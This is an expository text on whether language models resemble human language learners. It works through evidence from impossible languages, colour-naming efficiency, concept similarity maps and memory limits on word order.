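People can learn only 15 of the 55 codes that networks easily learn, or 27%. But only the codes in the top row ever come into use, and networks easily learn 75% of those, so someone who tests networks on them may conclude that networks and people have similar inductive biases.

Further work on the 20 codes cannot reveal the other 40. The top row would be the same if networks could learn none of the remaining 80 codes, in which case their limits would be much like ours. It would also be the same if they could learn 60 of the 80. They would then learn 75% of the codes in both rows, so knowing whether people can learn a code would not help us predict whether networks can.

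The example as given lies in between. Networks find it easy to learn 75% of the codes that people can learn and 50% of those that people can't, so the two kinds of learner have something in common. Measuring how much requires testing networks on codes that people can't learn. Fairly few tests would be enough to show that networks find some of these codes easy. Testing ten of the 80, picked at random, would have less than a one in a thousand chance of missing all 40 that networks find easy.

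Real experimenters have no list to draw from, so they have to invent codes and need some reason to believe that people could not learn them. An invented language may also be hard for a network just because it is more complicated. Linguists are having this argument about so-called impossible languages. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, conclude that language models often learn many of them just as well as real ones. Futrell and Mahowald object that a central study found every altered version of English it tested harder for models to learn than English.

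### When a resemblance counts as evidence

Bayes' rule, which the learners in the previous section used to choose a language, also tells researchers how far a result should move them between two explanations. In its simplest form,

new odds = old odds × P(result | first explanation) / P(result | second explanation).

Suppose a network trained on English has a 0.9 probability of resembling people, whether the shared-task or the human-data explanation is true. (This number is also invented.) Observing the resemblance multiplies the odds between the two explanations by 0.9/0.9 = 1, which leaves them unchanged. Observing it in a hundred more networks trained on English wouldn't change them either.

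Suppose researchers train a network on data that people had no part in making, and the probability that it will resemble people is 0.6 if the shared-task explanation is right but only 0.1 if the human-data explanation is right. The first figure is not higher because the task may be too easy or too unlike the human one. If the network does resemble people, the odds of the shared-task explanation over the human-data one rise sixfold. Someone who began at 50% for the shared-task explanation should move to 86%, and someone who began at 20% should move to 60%. If the network does not resemble people, the odds are instead multiplied by 0.4/0.9, and the person who began at 50% should drop to 31%.

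The English result is still evidence against other ideas. Before language models worked well, a sceptic might have said that a network could never handle grammar as people do, and given the resemblance a probability of 0.1. Finding the resemblance would then shift the odds against the sceptic by a factor of 9. But the result doesn't help us choose between two explanations that both predicted it.

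Two independent results that each shift the odds by a factor of 6 would together shift them by a factor of 36. But experiments with two transformers trained on much the same data are far from independent, so their factors should not simply be multiplied. And if the human data and the task each produced half of a resemblance, a calculation that treats them as competing explanations will strongly favor one when it should estimate how much each contributed.

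### Same predictions, different routes

So far "resemblance" could mean resemblance in behaviour, representation or algorithm, and training data affect these to different degrees. Training lowers a language model's average error per word. The error on each word is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This error depends only on the model's predictions, so two networks that always make the same predictions have the same error on every text, however differently they work inside.

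Human-shaped data therefore train a network to predict what people write but leave open how it does so, just as the task of multiplying left open how the two calculators did it. *Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026) gives the example of the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. An iterative program reaches the tenth number, 55, after 8 additions, while a simple recursive one, which works out every number from scratch each time, needs 54.

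Human texts contain some traces of how people process language. Writers make slips, avoid sentences that overload the reader's memory, and sometimes write out their reasoning step by step. A network has to reproduce these traces to predict the text well, but it doesn't have to process language the way the writers did.

Griffiths and colleagues make a similar distinction using the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate the problem a system solves from the steps it takes and the physical parts that carry them out. Cognitive scientists long took people's ability to recombine familiar ideas as evidence that the mind works with symbols and rules. Neural networks can now do this too, but Griffiths and colleagues stress that they do it only after training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics. They conclude that symbols and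 rules are a good description of the problem that people and networks both solve. The older evidence doesn't settle whether either of them solves it by manipulating symbols.

A learner's inductive bias determines which of the many possible routes it takes. Futrell and Mahowald describe the surprising finding that very large networks often generalise better than smaller ones, apparently because they are more strongly biased towards simple solutions. Statisticians used to expect that a network large enough to memorise its training data would do so and then fail on new examples. If people are also biased towards simple solutions, they and the networks might take similar routes, but only if what is simple for a transformer is also simple for a brain, which nobody has shown in general.

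### Do hard tasks have few solutions?

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins propose another reason to expect similar routes. Their contravariance principle holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that both manage a hard task are likely to resemble each other. ("Contravariant" here means that one quantity goes down as the other goes up.)

There are scores of methods for sorting a list of numbers, so if a computer and a clerk both sort a list correctly, we learn little about how either did it. Fewer methods work for vision, because it has to be fast and reliable in any light. When engineers trained networks to recognise objects, the early layers developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex, and later layers matched later stages of visual processing in primates. Futrell and Mahowald apply the same principle to language, because a speaker also has to meet many requirements,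 such as storing thousands of words and combining them quickly in new ways. They therefore expect the brain's solution and the transformer's to have some features in common.

Part of the principle is a matter of logic, since adding a requirement can never increase the number of solutions. But many solutions could remain, and they might be nothing like one another. Yamins and Nayebi give a theorem that makes the principle more exact for certain networks. For each layer, they measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units the layer must use to do the task. If a linear transformation turns one network's representations into the other's at both this layer and the next, the share of units with an exact counterpart in the other network is at least that number divided by the size of the layer. In a layer of 1,000 units, the theorem guarantees counterparts for 60% of the units if the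 task requires 600 of them, but for only 1% if it requires 10.

So the strength of the guarantee depends on a number that researchers haven't yet measured for language models. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that it is fairly high, because larger models keep getting better at prediction, which suggests that the extra units are useful. Their result about matches spreading back from the last layer assumes that networks have no spare units and that training doesn't steer them towards the theorem's rare exceptions. They leave both assumptions for others to test in brains and machines.

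The theorems also concern two solutions to the same task, but people use language to ask for things, make friends and win arguments, while a language model's basic training is to predict text. Even if prediction is a large part of what human listeners do, the amount of data differs. The commentary *A promise of LLMs* contrasts about 30 trillion words for large models with roughly 100 million for a person, and argues that the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the principle. The principle itself suggests why, since learning from 300,000 times as much text is an easier task, and easier tasks have more solutions, including some that would be useless to a child.

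### Aliens, sharks and dolphins

In *Are Language Models Models?*, a reply to Futrell and Mahowald, Resnik asks readers to imagine two aliens who land on Earth after billions of years of separate evolution. Within a year they have read nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists, and they let scientists examine their brains freely. Resnik asks why anyone would expect to find human mechanisms there. He thinks many people assume that language models must work like us because they do something so human so well, and he calls this "the argument from amazingness".

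The objection to contravariance itself is that a hard problem can have quite different solutions. Sharks and dolphins both hunt in the sea, but sharks can find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins send out sounds and listen for echoes. Resnik also doubts that language resembles vision, because language breaks down into very different subproblems. He adds that medical researchers want evidence of a shared mechanism before they choose an animal to stand in for people. They study influenza in ferrets because ferret lungs resemble human lungs, and tumours in mice because mice share the relevant genes with us. Resnik thinks this evidence is missing for language models, though he considers them very useful as tools, for instance to estimate how predictable a word is.

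In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald accept the aliens as a good picture of the present situation and say they would be glad to study them. They reject the division of language into separate subproblems, citing experiments that suggest people process grammar and meaning together. In response to the shark example, they imagine dolphin scientists who suddenly get sharks to examine. The dolphins would learn a great deal about what catching prey requires, even from an animal that does it differently. Futrell and Mahowald also concede that convergence may be possible in theory and still not happen, so researchers have to check whether it does.

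This is a good defence of studying language models, but it partly concedes the point in dispute. If sharks are worth studying even though they hunt differently, then being worth studying is not evidence of a shared mechanism. The aliens are also a problem for both sides. They learned to talk by reading, so human texts alone might explain why their conversation sounds human, in which case it would tell us little about their brains.

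Sharks and dolphins are also a textbook example of convergence. Both have streamlined bodies, fins and a powerful tail, although dolphins descend from land mammals. Water resists fast swimmers so strongly that few body shapes work well, but there are several good ways to find prey. Contravariance can therefore hold for one part of a problem and fail for another. Some features of language processing may likewise have few good solutions while others have several, and researchers can only find out which by testing the features separately.

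### What the explanations predict

Researchers can alter a human language, for example by reordering the words of English sentences according to an invented rule, and train a network on the result. The human-data explanation predicts that the network will lose any human-like habits that depended on the old word order and keep the rest. The shared-task explanation predicts that it will still tend towards the human solution, and will have difficulty learning rules that people cannot learn. The shared-world explanation makes no clear prediction about grammar, but it predicts that the network's concepts will stay human-like as long as the altered sentences still describe the same world.

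| Training data | If the shared world explains the resemblance | If the shared task explains it | If human data explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered human language | Concepts stay human-like | Human-like solutions persist, and rules that people cannot learn are hard for networks too | Human-like habits disappear where the alteration removed their basis |
| Computer code | Little resemblance in everyday concepts, perhaps some in number and logic | Resemblance in handling order, nesting and distant links | Some resemblance, because people designed and wrote the code |
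| No human data | Resemblance where the data record the same reality | Resemblance where the task is similar and hard enough | No more resemblance than in an untrained control network |

Computer code is a weak test because people designed programming languages for people to read, and programmers fill their code with English names and comments. In the invented calculation above, if the human-data explanation were true, a network trained on non-human data would have a 0.1 probability of resembling people. For code, 0.5 might be fairer, and a resemblance would then shift the odds by a factor of only 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Replacing the names with random strings and deleting the comments would make the test stricter, though people would still have invented the code's grammar.

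Data that people did not produce can better distinguish the explanations, but only if the task is hard. If a network trained on an easy task turns out unlike people, that does not count against the shared-task explanation, which does not predict a resemblance on easy tasks. The shared-world explanation depends less on the task. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts some agreement even between networks with different tasks, provided their data come from the same reality. Yamins and Nayebi expect this agreement to be much weaker than that between two solutions to one hard task. A slight resemblance could therefore support the shared-world explanation, or it could come from the transformer design, which engineers kept because it worked on human text. An untrained control network would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

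## Words: human categories in what networks learn from text

Some languages use one word for hand and arm, or for wood and tree, where English has two. Every vocabulary is a compromise between precision and effort. With a name for each visible shade, speakers could describe colours very exactly, but nobody could learn all the names. One word for all colours would take no effort to learn, but a listener couldn't tell which colour was meant. The students who passed alien languages down a chain reached similar compromises, and kept far more words when the words also had to distinguish pictures.

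Colour is the best-studied case because the World Color Survey asked native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies to name the same 330 coloured chips.

### How many colour words are worth having

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, turned the compromise into a calculation. A speaker sees a chip and wants a listener to think of the same colour. Since the speaker's impression is slightly blurred, the model treats it as a meaning m, which gives a probability to every colour u that the chip might be. The speaker chooses a word w with probability q(w|m), and the listener works out from the word which colours are likely. An efficient language makes the following quantity as small as possible:

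F = I(M;W) − β × I(W;U).

I(M;W) is the complexity of the vocabulary, the average number of bits a word carries about the speaker's meaning. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. I(W;U) is the vocabulary's accuracy, the number of bits the listener gets about the colour itself. β sets the weight of a bit of accuracy relative to a bit of complexity. This approach is called the information bottleneck because the word is a narrow passage through which the speaker tries to send as much useful information as possible.

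Suppose there are only four colours, two reds and two blues, all equally common. Speakers never confuse red with blue, but on seeing one of the reds they are only 75% sure which red it is, and the same goes for the blues.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 |
| Two words, each for one red and one blue | 1 | 0.19 |
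| Four words | 2 | 1.19 |

Two words are much more useful if they group colours that look alike. Going from two words to four adds another bit of complexity but only 0.19 bits of accuracy, because speakers can't reliably tell the two reds apart. Of these four vocabularies, the one with a word for red and a word for blue is best for any β between 1 and about 5.3.

For each real language, Zaslavsky and colleagues found the β at which its colour vocabulary came closest to the best possible one. This β averaged 1.03, so speakers seem to value accuracy only slightly more than simplicity. The languages fell short of the optimum by 0.18 bits on average, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by the number of colour words.

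Zaslavsky and colleagues tested whether any sensible way of naming colours would come close to the optimum. They made 39 variants of each language by shifting its whole pattern of names around the colour circle, which moved the boundaries to other hues but kept the arrangement of the categories. In 93% of the languages, the real pattern came closer to the optimum than all 39 variants.

The theory also accounts for vague boundaries. Agarabi and Dyimini both have six main colour categories, but only Dyimini speakers largely agree on a word for blue. A tiny increase in β takes the optimal vocabulary from one state to the other. The theory does worse with the simplest vocabularies. It predicts that yellow is among the first colours to get a name, but the languages with the fewest colour words mainly name black, white and red.

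These figures describe the average speaker of each language, and individuals can differ a lot. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that Hadza speakers in Tanzania could name, on average, only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and that which tiles they could name varied from person to person. Still, in 74% of cases, the tiles a speaker gave the same name fell within a single colour category known from other languages around the world. A language model's training text also combines many people's writing, so it may contain distinctions that few individual writers make.

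### Efficient for whom?

The optimum in this theory depends on human colour vision. Zaslavsky and colleagues placed the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two nearby colours matches how different they look to people. A bird with different eyes would need different distances, so its best vocabulary might differ. The researchers also used the naming data to estimate how often speakers need to mention each colour. This could be circular, so it matters that they tested the estimate on languages they had left out of it. Assuming instead that speakers need to mention all colours equally often raised the average shortfall only to 0.24.

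Efficient naming doesn't require human speakers. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) had pairs of networks play a game in which they exchanged symbols to tell colours apart. The networks' vocabularies balanced accuracy and complexity much as human ones do. Chaabouni and colleagues found that this depended on the symbols being discrete, and conclude that efficient colour naming comes from communicating with discrete symbols in general and doesn't require specifically human biology. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023), networks that both learned from earlier networks and communicated with each other developed names that were more clearly efficient and human-like than those of networks that did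 only one.

So the tendency to compress may be common to many learners, as the shared-task explanation holds. But although Chaabouni and colleagues' networks formed the colour categories themselves, they were given the colours as points in CIELAB, a map of how similar colours look to humans.

### From neighbouring words to distances

A language model that learns only from text has no such map and has to find any structure in how people use words. If a language has one word for green and blue, writers use it for both grass and sky, so the nouns for grass and sky appear near the same colour word, which they would not do in English. Such habits affect co-occurrence, or how often two words appear close together.

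Raw counts are misleading because common words appear near everything. Researchers therefore compare the actual count with the count expected by chance, and take the logarithm of the ratio:

PMI = log(P(i,j) / (P(i) × P(j))).

Here PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the two words, and P(i,j) is how often they occur together. Suppose that of a million passages, 1,000 contain "ski" and 10,000 contain "December". By chance, 10 passages would contain both. If 40 do, the PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. If "August" is as common as "December" but appears with "ski" in only 2 passages, the PMI is log 0.2, or about −1.6.

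Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how a table of such numbers determines the positions of words. They start with word embedding models, simple networks that learn one fixed vector per word from co-occurrence alone. Training adjusts the vectors so that multiplying two of them, number by number, and adding up the products gives roughly the PMI of the two words. The vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they keep only the strongest patterns in the table.

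For example, suppose each season has a value of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. Then placing winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1) reproduces the whole table. The dot product of winter and summer is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = −1. The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the model has received only counts.

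Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors form a circle whenever co-occurrence depends only on how far apart two words are on a repeating scale. The vectors then consist of sine and cosine waves, and the slowest and strongest pair forms the circle. If the scale has two ends, as with historical years, the vectors form an open curve. They found both shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. For the 48 contiguous US states, the theory predicted the main patterns in the vectors from geographical distance.

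They then deleted all the data on how often months co-occur with each other and rebuilt the vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order, leaving out May because it is also a common verb. Many other words vary with the time of year, such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane", and a month's relation to them is enough to place it. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries in a table of 25,000 words by 25,000, while the seasonal pattern affects a large part of the table.

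None of this depends on why the words co-occur. The Earth's orbit causes the seasons, which favours the shared-world explanation, but "ski" goes with December only because most of the writers live north of the equator. A network trained only on text by Australians would put skiing next to July. Karkada and colleagues treat the colour wheel as another repeating scale and cite work that found hues arranged in a circle inside language models, but their own tests covered only time and place.

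### Colour without eyes

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks can learn from text alone how colours relate to each other. They used BERT and two similar models, all tiny by today's standards. They took the 18 most common colour words from a survey of 51 American English speakers and, for each word, averaged the positions in CIELAB colour space of the colour chips that people gave that name. They then took the models' representations of the same words, mostly in sentences such as "the skirt is red", and used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the distances between the representations with the distances between the colours.

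BERT's representations of colour words weakly matched human colour space, with correlations of about 0.25 in its best layers. Shuffling the colours removed the effect, so the match was not due to chance. The older FastText method reached 0.23, and plain tables of word co-occurrence (PMI) reached 0.11 to 0.17, so much of the colour structure came from simple co-occurrence. Larger versions of BERT matched human colour space better than smaller ones.

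The details suggest how people's habits got into the networks. Warm colours such as red and yellow fitted better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this with research by Gibson and others, who found that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones, probably because the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool-coloured. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, like "Red Army" and "Black Death", fitted worse. Plain statements such as "the banana is yellow" did not seem to help.

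Colour also lets us compare what a network learns with both physics and human perception. Wavelengths of visible light run in a line from violet to red, with orange near the red end, so a network that had learned this order would put violet and orange far apart. But in both BERT and CIELAB, a colour space modelled on human perception, the closest neighbours of violet included pink and orange. This supports the human-data explanation, though not conclusively, because violets and pinks are also flowers and an orange is a fruit, and these meanings could bring the words together. People can learn about colour through language too. Abdou and colleagues cite studies in which people blind from birth knew a great deal about which colours are similar and which objects have them.

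### Language models name the chips

In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) gave the 330 chips to 39 newer models, usually as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light, and asked for English colour names. Google's Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came close to English speakers' naming, but many others did not, including the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Olmo 2 32B divided the colours more like some little-documented languages in the World Color Survey. Olmo's agreement with English hardly rose while it was learning to predict text. It improved mostly during instruction tuning, a later stage in which a model trains on examples of requests and good answers.

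To find out whether the models were only repeating what they had read, Imel and Zaslavsky used iterated learning. A model received some of the chips as number triples with invented names such as "tovo" and "feglu", and then had to name all 330. A random sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. The instructions did not mention colour. The names were random at first, but after about four rounds they were nearly as efficient as possible and more like human colour names. Only Gemini developed vocabularies as varied in complexity as those of real languages, while the three other models ended up with simple ones.

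Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficient categories and are not just imitating their training data. The invented names rule out copying of English colour words, but every model had already read a vast amount of human text, and on the web three numbers between 0 and 1 often stand for a colour. When Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the test with circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them, Gemini had difficulty with the numbers and developed neat categories only when it received pictures. They attribute this to the likely absence of online text connecting such numbers with what people see. By the same reasoning, text about colour codes probably helped the models with the colour chips. All the models also struggled to match English names when the colours were given as CIELAB coordinates, which reflect human perception better but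 are much rarer in ordinary text.

The bias may therefore come from human data, and Imel and Zaslavsky themselves say its origin is unclear. Chaabouni and colleagues' networks are better evidence that efficiency doesn't depend on human text, because their only training was a colour game.

### 1,854 objects

Most words don't have a ready-made map like CIELAB, so researchers build one from people's judgements. In the largest such effort, Hebart and colleagues showed 12,340 people sets of three items from a collection of 1,854 everyday objects and asked them to pick the odd one out in each set, collecting 4.7 million choices.

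Du and colleagues, who wrote that human-like concepts "emerge naturally" in language models, compared people with ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 on this task. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes their method for estimating how similar objects are from these choices. The method gives each object a score of zero or more on a small number of dimensions, with most scores close to zero. It calculates the similarity of two objects by multiplying their scores on each dimension and adding the results. It then adjusts the scores until the two most similar of three objects are usually the two left after a person or model picked the odd one out.

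The result was a map with 66 dimensions for people and a separate map for each model. Most of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, for example as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". The models' maps agreed strongly with the human one, and also with activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places.

But people had arranged nearly everything about this comparison. They chose the task, the objects, which all have English names, and a method that describes any set of answers with a few positive dimensions. ChatGPT received the objects as words, so it never had to work out where one kind of object ends and another begins. Ramidi and Scharp raise a broader form of this objection, that the shared structure could come from the methods of analysis, the way human brains process information, or the environments people live in on Earth.

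The agreement is real despite the objection, because the same method applied to random answers would not have produced a human-like map. But the objection does mean that the result covers only categories people already had, much as tests on existing languages cover only the top row of the table of a hundred codes. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists human dimensions of two kinds. Some, such as "metallic or artificial" and "long or thin", are properties an alien might measure. Others, such as "valuable or precious", "household" and "feminine (stereotypical)", depend on what people do with the objects and think about them. A network that shares dimensions of the second kind has almost certainly learned them from people.

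### Coarser and different concepts

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, tested 77 models on 128 of the same objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third. The researchers built a map from each model's answers, then rotated, shifted and scaled it to fit the human map as well as possible. Even the best models' maps accounted for only about half of the variation in the human map.

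Instruction tuning predicted the match better than any other factor, including model size. It pulled objects of the same category closer together and pushed different categories apart. The human-data explanation fits this well, since instruction tuning adds examples of what people consider a good answer. But tuning also makes models better at answering questions, and an untuned model might encode which objects are alike and still do badly on the test. Models that matched people better also scored higher on a separate test of following instructions, with a correlation of 0.68.

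If models resemble people because both represent the same world, training on pictures as well as text should make them more similar. Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit, and a slight disadvantage after allowing for other differences between the models, although only a few of their models had trained on pictures. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) suggests that pictures do help. It compared ratings of 4,442 words by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people's ratings. Both models agreed well with people on matters such as emotion, but less well on what things look or feel like and how people move when using them, so text seems to convey some parts of a concept much better than others. GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did, and the improvement was linked to its additional training on images.

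*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares human and language-model concepts in terms of compression. Groups of words formed from the models' representations broadly matched human categories, but were more compact by an information-theoretic measure and missed finer distinctions. The paper suggests that people accept less efficient categories because they need flexible, detailed concepts. Despite the apparent conflict, this may be consistent with the finding that human colour names are nearly optimal, because efficiency depends on which distinctions matter. People need to know more about a thing than how writers use the word for it, so a category that looks inefficient by one set of distances may be efficient by another.

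### Separating the world from the words

One way to find out which categories are visible in the world is to study networks that learn from images. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), such networks represented food and animals much as people do, but not objects related to royalty or sport. This makes sense for royalty, because a crown and a throne look nothing alike, and grouping them requires knowing about kings. Networks trained on both images and text were among the closest matches to people for almost every concept. Text may have supplied the missing categories, but a network trained on a very large image collection did about as well, so the amount and variety of data could also be the reason.

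Languages that divide colours differently offer a more direct test. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). According to Imel and Zaslavsky, Marjieh and colleagues found that several GPT models can reproduce both the English and the Russian way of naming colours. The models therefore learn the colour boundaries of each language, but they learned from both languages at once. A cleaner experiment would train two identical networks, one on English and one on Russian, with texts on the same subjects, and compare how they represent objects rather than colour words. If the Russian network represented light blue and dark blue objects as less similar than the English one did, the language would have changed the network's concepts as well as its vocabulary.

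Researchers could also replace "blue" and "green" with a single invented word throughout an English corpus. Karkada and colleagues' experiment with the months suggests that a network's representations of "sky" and "grass" would barely change, because thousands of other words still distinguish them. But this would not prove that the distinction came from the world, since the people who wrote those words could see the difference between blue and green.

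To get around this, the comparison needs a case in which surfaces look the same to people but differ in physical measurements. The human eye has three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, so two surfaces that reflect quite different mixtures of light can look identical. Someone could train one network on what people write about such surfaces and another on the full spectrum of light the surfaces reflect. If only the first network treated the two surfaces as the same colour, it would have learned that from people.

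## Word order: memory limits in people and in networks

Speakers produce five or six syllables a second, and a listener's sensory trace of each sound fades in less than a tenth of a second. People can also remember only four to seven unrelated items in order. These limits, which Cornish and colleagues collect from earlier research, make it hard to explain how people follow a conversation. Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The Now-or-Never bottleneck*, argue that listeners have to process speech immediately or lose it. Listeners do this by chunking. They quickly turn sounds into words and words into phrases, and keep only the compressed version. Most people can't repeat twelve random letters, but they can easily repeat twelve letters that spell three words.

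In *Linguistics, cognitive psychology, and the now or never bottleneck*, Katzir and Endress question both Christiansen and Chater's premise that memory for words is lost rapidly and the consequences they draw from it. They point out that the evidence for this premise comes from tests of explicit memory. Earlier words may also leave traces in the brain that later words alter but don't erase. But even if memory fades gradually, listeners can use recent words more reliably than older ones, so languages would still benefit from keeping related words together.

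Memory limits alone can give sequences more structure, as Cornish and colleagues found with their chains of people recalling strings. Each of the eight chains had ten people and began with fifteen strings of three to five consonants, such as MSMF. These first strings had almost no repeated patterns. The researchers swapped the letters for others after each person so that acronyms could not build up. The average number of strings people recalled correctly rose from 3.5 at the start to 7.9 by the end, although the strings had not become shorter. The strings had come to share more fragments of two or three letters, which people could remember as chunks.

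Chunks also seem to affect how people connect words. In *Chunk boundaries disrupt dependency processing in an AG*, brain recordings of people listening to sequences from an artificial grammar (AG) indicate that a link between two separated elements is harder to process when they fall into different chunks.

### Related words stand close together

A dependency is a link between two words in a sentence, such as a verb and its object, and its length is the number of places from one word to the other. In "Mia threw away the letter that her brother had sent from Rome", "away" is one place from "threw" and "letter" is three. Moving "away" to the end of the sentence puts "letter" two places from "threw" but "away" ten, so the total length rises from 4 to 12. The longer version is grammatical, but few people would say it. People readily say "Mia threw the letter away", where "away" is only three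 places from the verb.

Behaghel's Law, an old principle in linguistics, holds that what belongs together mentally is placed close together. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) summarise modern research on dependency length, the distance between linked words. Sentences become harder to understand as this distance grows, and studies across many languages have found that word orders tend to keep linked words close together.

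Dependency length requires a grammatical analysis of each sentence and doesn't explain why the parts of a word stay together. Information locality is the more general idea that elements which predict each other tend to be close together. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, try to derive both this tendency and the existence of words and phrases from a single limit on prediction.

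### How much of the past does a predictor need?

The limit concerns predictive information, the amount of information about a sequence's past that is needed to predict its future. Futrell and Hahn calculate it as

E = Σ (hₙ − h), summed over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Here hₙ is the average uncertainty, in bits, about a symbol given only the n − 1 symbols before it. For example, h₁ is the uncertainty with no context, and h₃ is the uncertainty after two symbols. As the context gets longer, hₙ falls towards h, the uncertainty that remains however long the context is. The difference hₙ − h is therefore the extra uncertainty that comes from using only n − 1 symbols of context.

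Three simple sequences of a's and b's show how the sum behaves.

| Sequence | Uncertainty | E (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a fair coin | Always 1 bit | 0 |
| a and b in alternation | h₁ = 1, then 0 | 1 |
| A random block of five letters, repeated for ever | h₁ to h₅ = 1, then 0 | 5 |

The coin tosses are impossible to predict, so remembering them doesn't help. In the other two sequences, one earlier letter completely determines each new one. The predictor has to remember 1 bit if that letter comes immediately before the new one, but 5 bits if it is five places back, because it must keep all the letters in between for later use. Long-distance links therefore require more memory even when they are perfectly reliable.

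### Three coins

Futrell and Hahn's main example is a language for reporting one toss each of three weighted coins, which land heads about 67%, 72% and 77% of the time. Each report is three letters long, using only a and b, and a marker separates it from the next report.

One possible code gives each coin its own letter, a for heads and b for tails. Its predictive information is exactly 2 bits. Because the coins are independent, the only thing from the past that helps predict what comes next is the current position in the cycle of three letters and a marker. The four positions are equally likely, so identifying one takes 2 bits.

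In another code, no letter stands for a single coin. Three heads is aaa, but changing the third coin to tails changes the whole string to bbb. This code is just as unambiguous, but its letters depend on each other, so remembering the beginning of a string helps to predict the rest. The predictive information rises to 2.17 bits. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight strings to the eight outcomes, only those with a separate letter for each coin reach the minimum predictive information.

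Iterated learning also favours languages whose parts have their own meanings, but Futrell and Hahn point out that this doesn't explain how people divide meaning among those parts. They imagine a language in which *gol* means a cat's head together with a dog's head, and *nar* means the two bodies. "A gol with a nar" would describe a cat with a dog. The language is systematic, but no real language divides the world like this.

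### Why some features share a word

Correlated features explain the difference. Suppose the second and third coins tend to land the same way up. The table gives two codes for this pair.

| Second and third coins | Probability | A letter for each coin | One word for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 5/9 | aa | aa |
| Heads, tails | 1/9 | ab | ab |
| Tails, heads | 1/9 | ba | bb |
| Tails, tails | 2/9 | bb | ba |

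When each coin has its own letter, the first letter of the pair carries 0.18 bits of information about the second. In the other code, the pair's second letter shows whether the two coins match, and no letter stands for the third coin alone. Whether they match depends much less on how the second coin landed than the third coin's result does, so the first letter carries only 0.02 bits about the second. Fusing the two coins into one word therefore makes the sequence easier to predict with little memory. A code that fuses the first two coins, which are unrelated, does much worse.

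A cat's head comes with a cat's body, so by the same reasoning one word should cover both. The word "cat" also combines being furry, being a mammal and much else, and no part of the word stands for fur. But the number of cats has little to do with what cats are like, and English expresses number separately with "-s". Futrell and Hahn checked this using people's ratings of how strongly English words involve each sense and each part of the body. The ratings were closely related to one another but hardly to whether the noun was plural.

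### Why words stay whole and phrases nest

To find out why speakers don't mix the letters of neighbouring words, Futrell and Hahn invented a language whose messages each consist of two four-letter words. They tried every reordering of the eight positions. The orders with the lowest predictive information all kept each word's letters together. Letters within a word predict each other, so separating them means a predictor must hold them in memory for longer. But some orders that kept words whole had higher predictive information than some that mixed them, which allows for exceptions such as Arabic, where the plural of *film* is *'aflām*.

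The same calculation produces phrases inside phrases. In another simulation, messages had six features. The first and second were strongly linked, as were the fourth and fifth. The third was more weakly linked to the first pair, and the sixth to the second pair, while the two groups of three were almost unrelated. The best orders kept each pair together and placed the feature more weakly linked to it alongside, so each group of three also stayed together. Similarly, the sentence "the big dog chased a small cat" keeps the words about the dog in one phrase and those about the cat in another.

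These simulations require only a sequence of symbols, a set of messages in which some features are more closely related than others, and a pressure to keep predictive information low. They make no assumptions about grammar in the speaker's head.

### Tests on real languages

Futrell and Hahn compared real words in 61 languages with versions whose sounds they had scrambled by a fixed rule. The rule kept the type of sound in each position so that people could still roughly pronounce the result. English "fasted", for example, might become "sefdat". The real words had lower predictive information in all 61 languages. In six languages with very different sound systems, it was lower by 0.7 to 1.7 bits.

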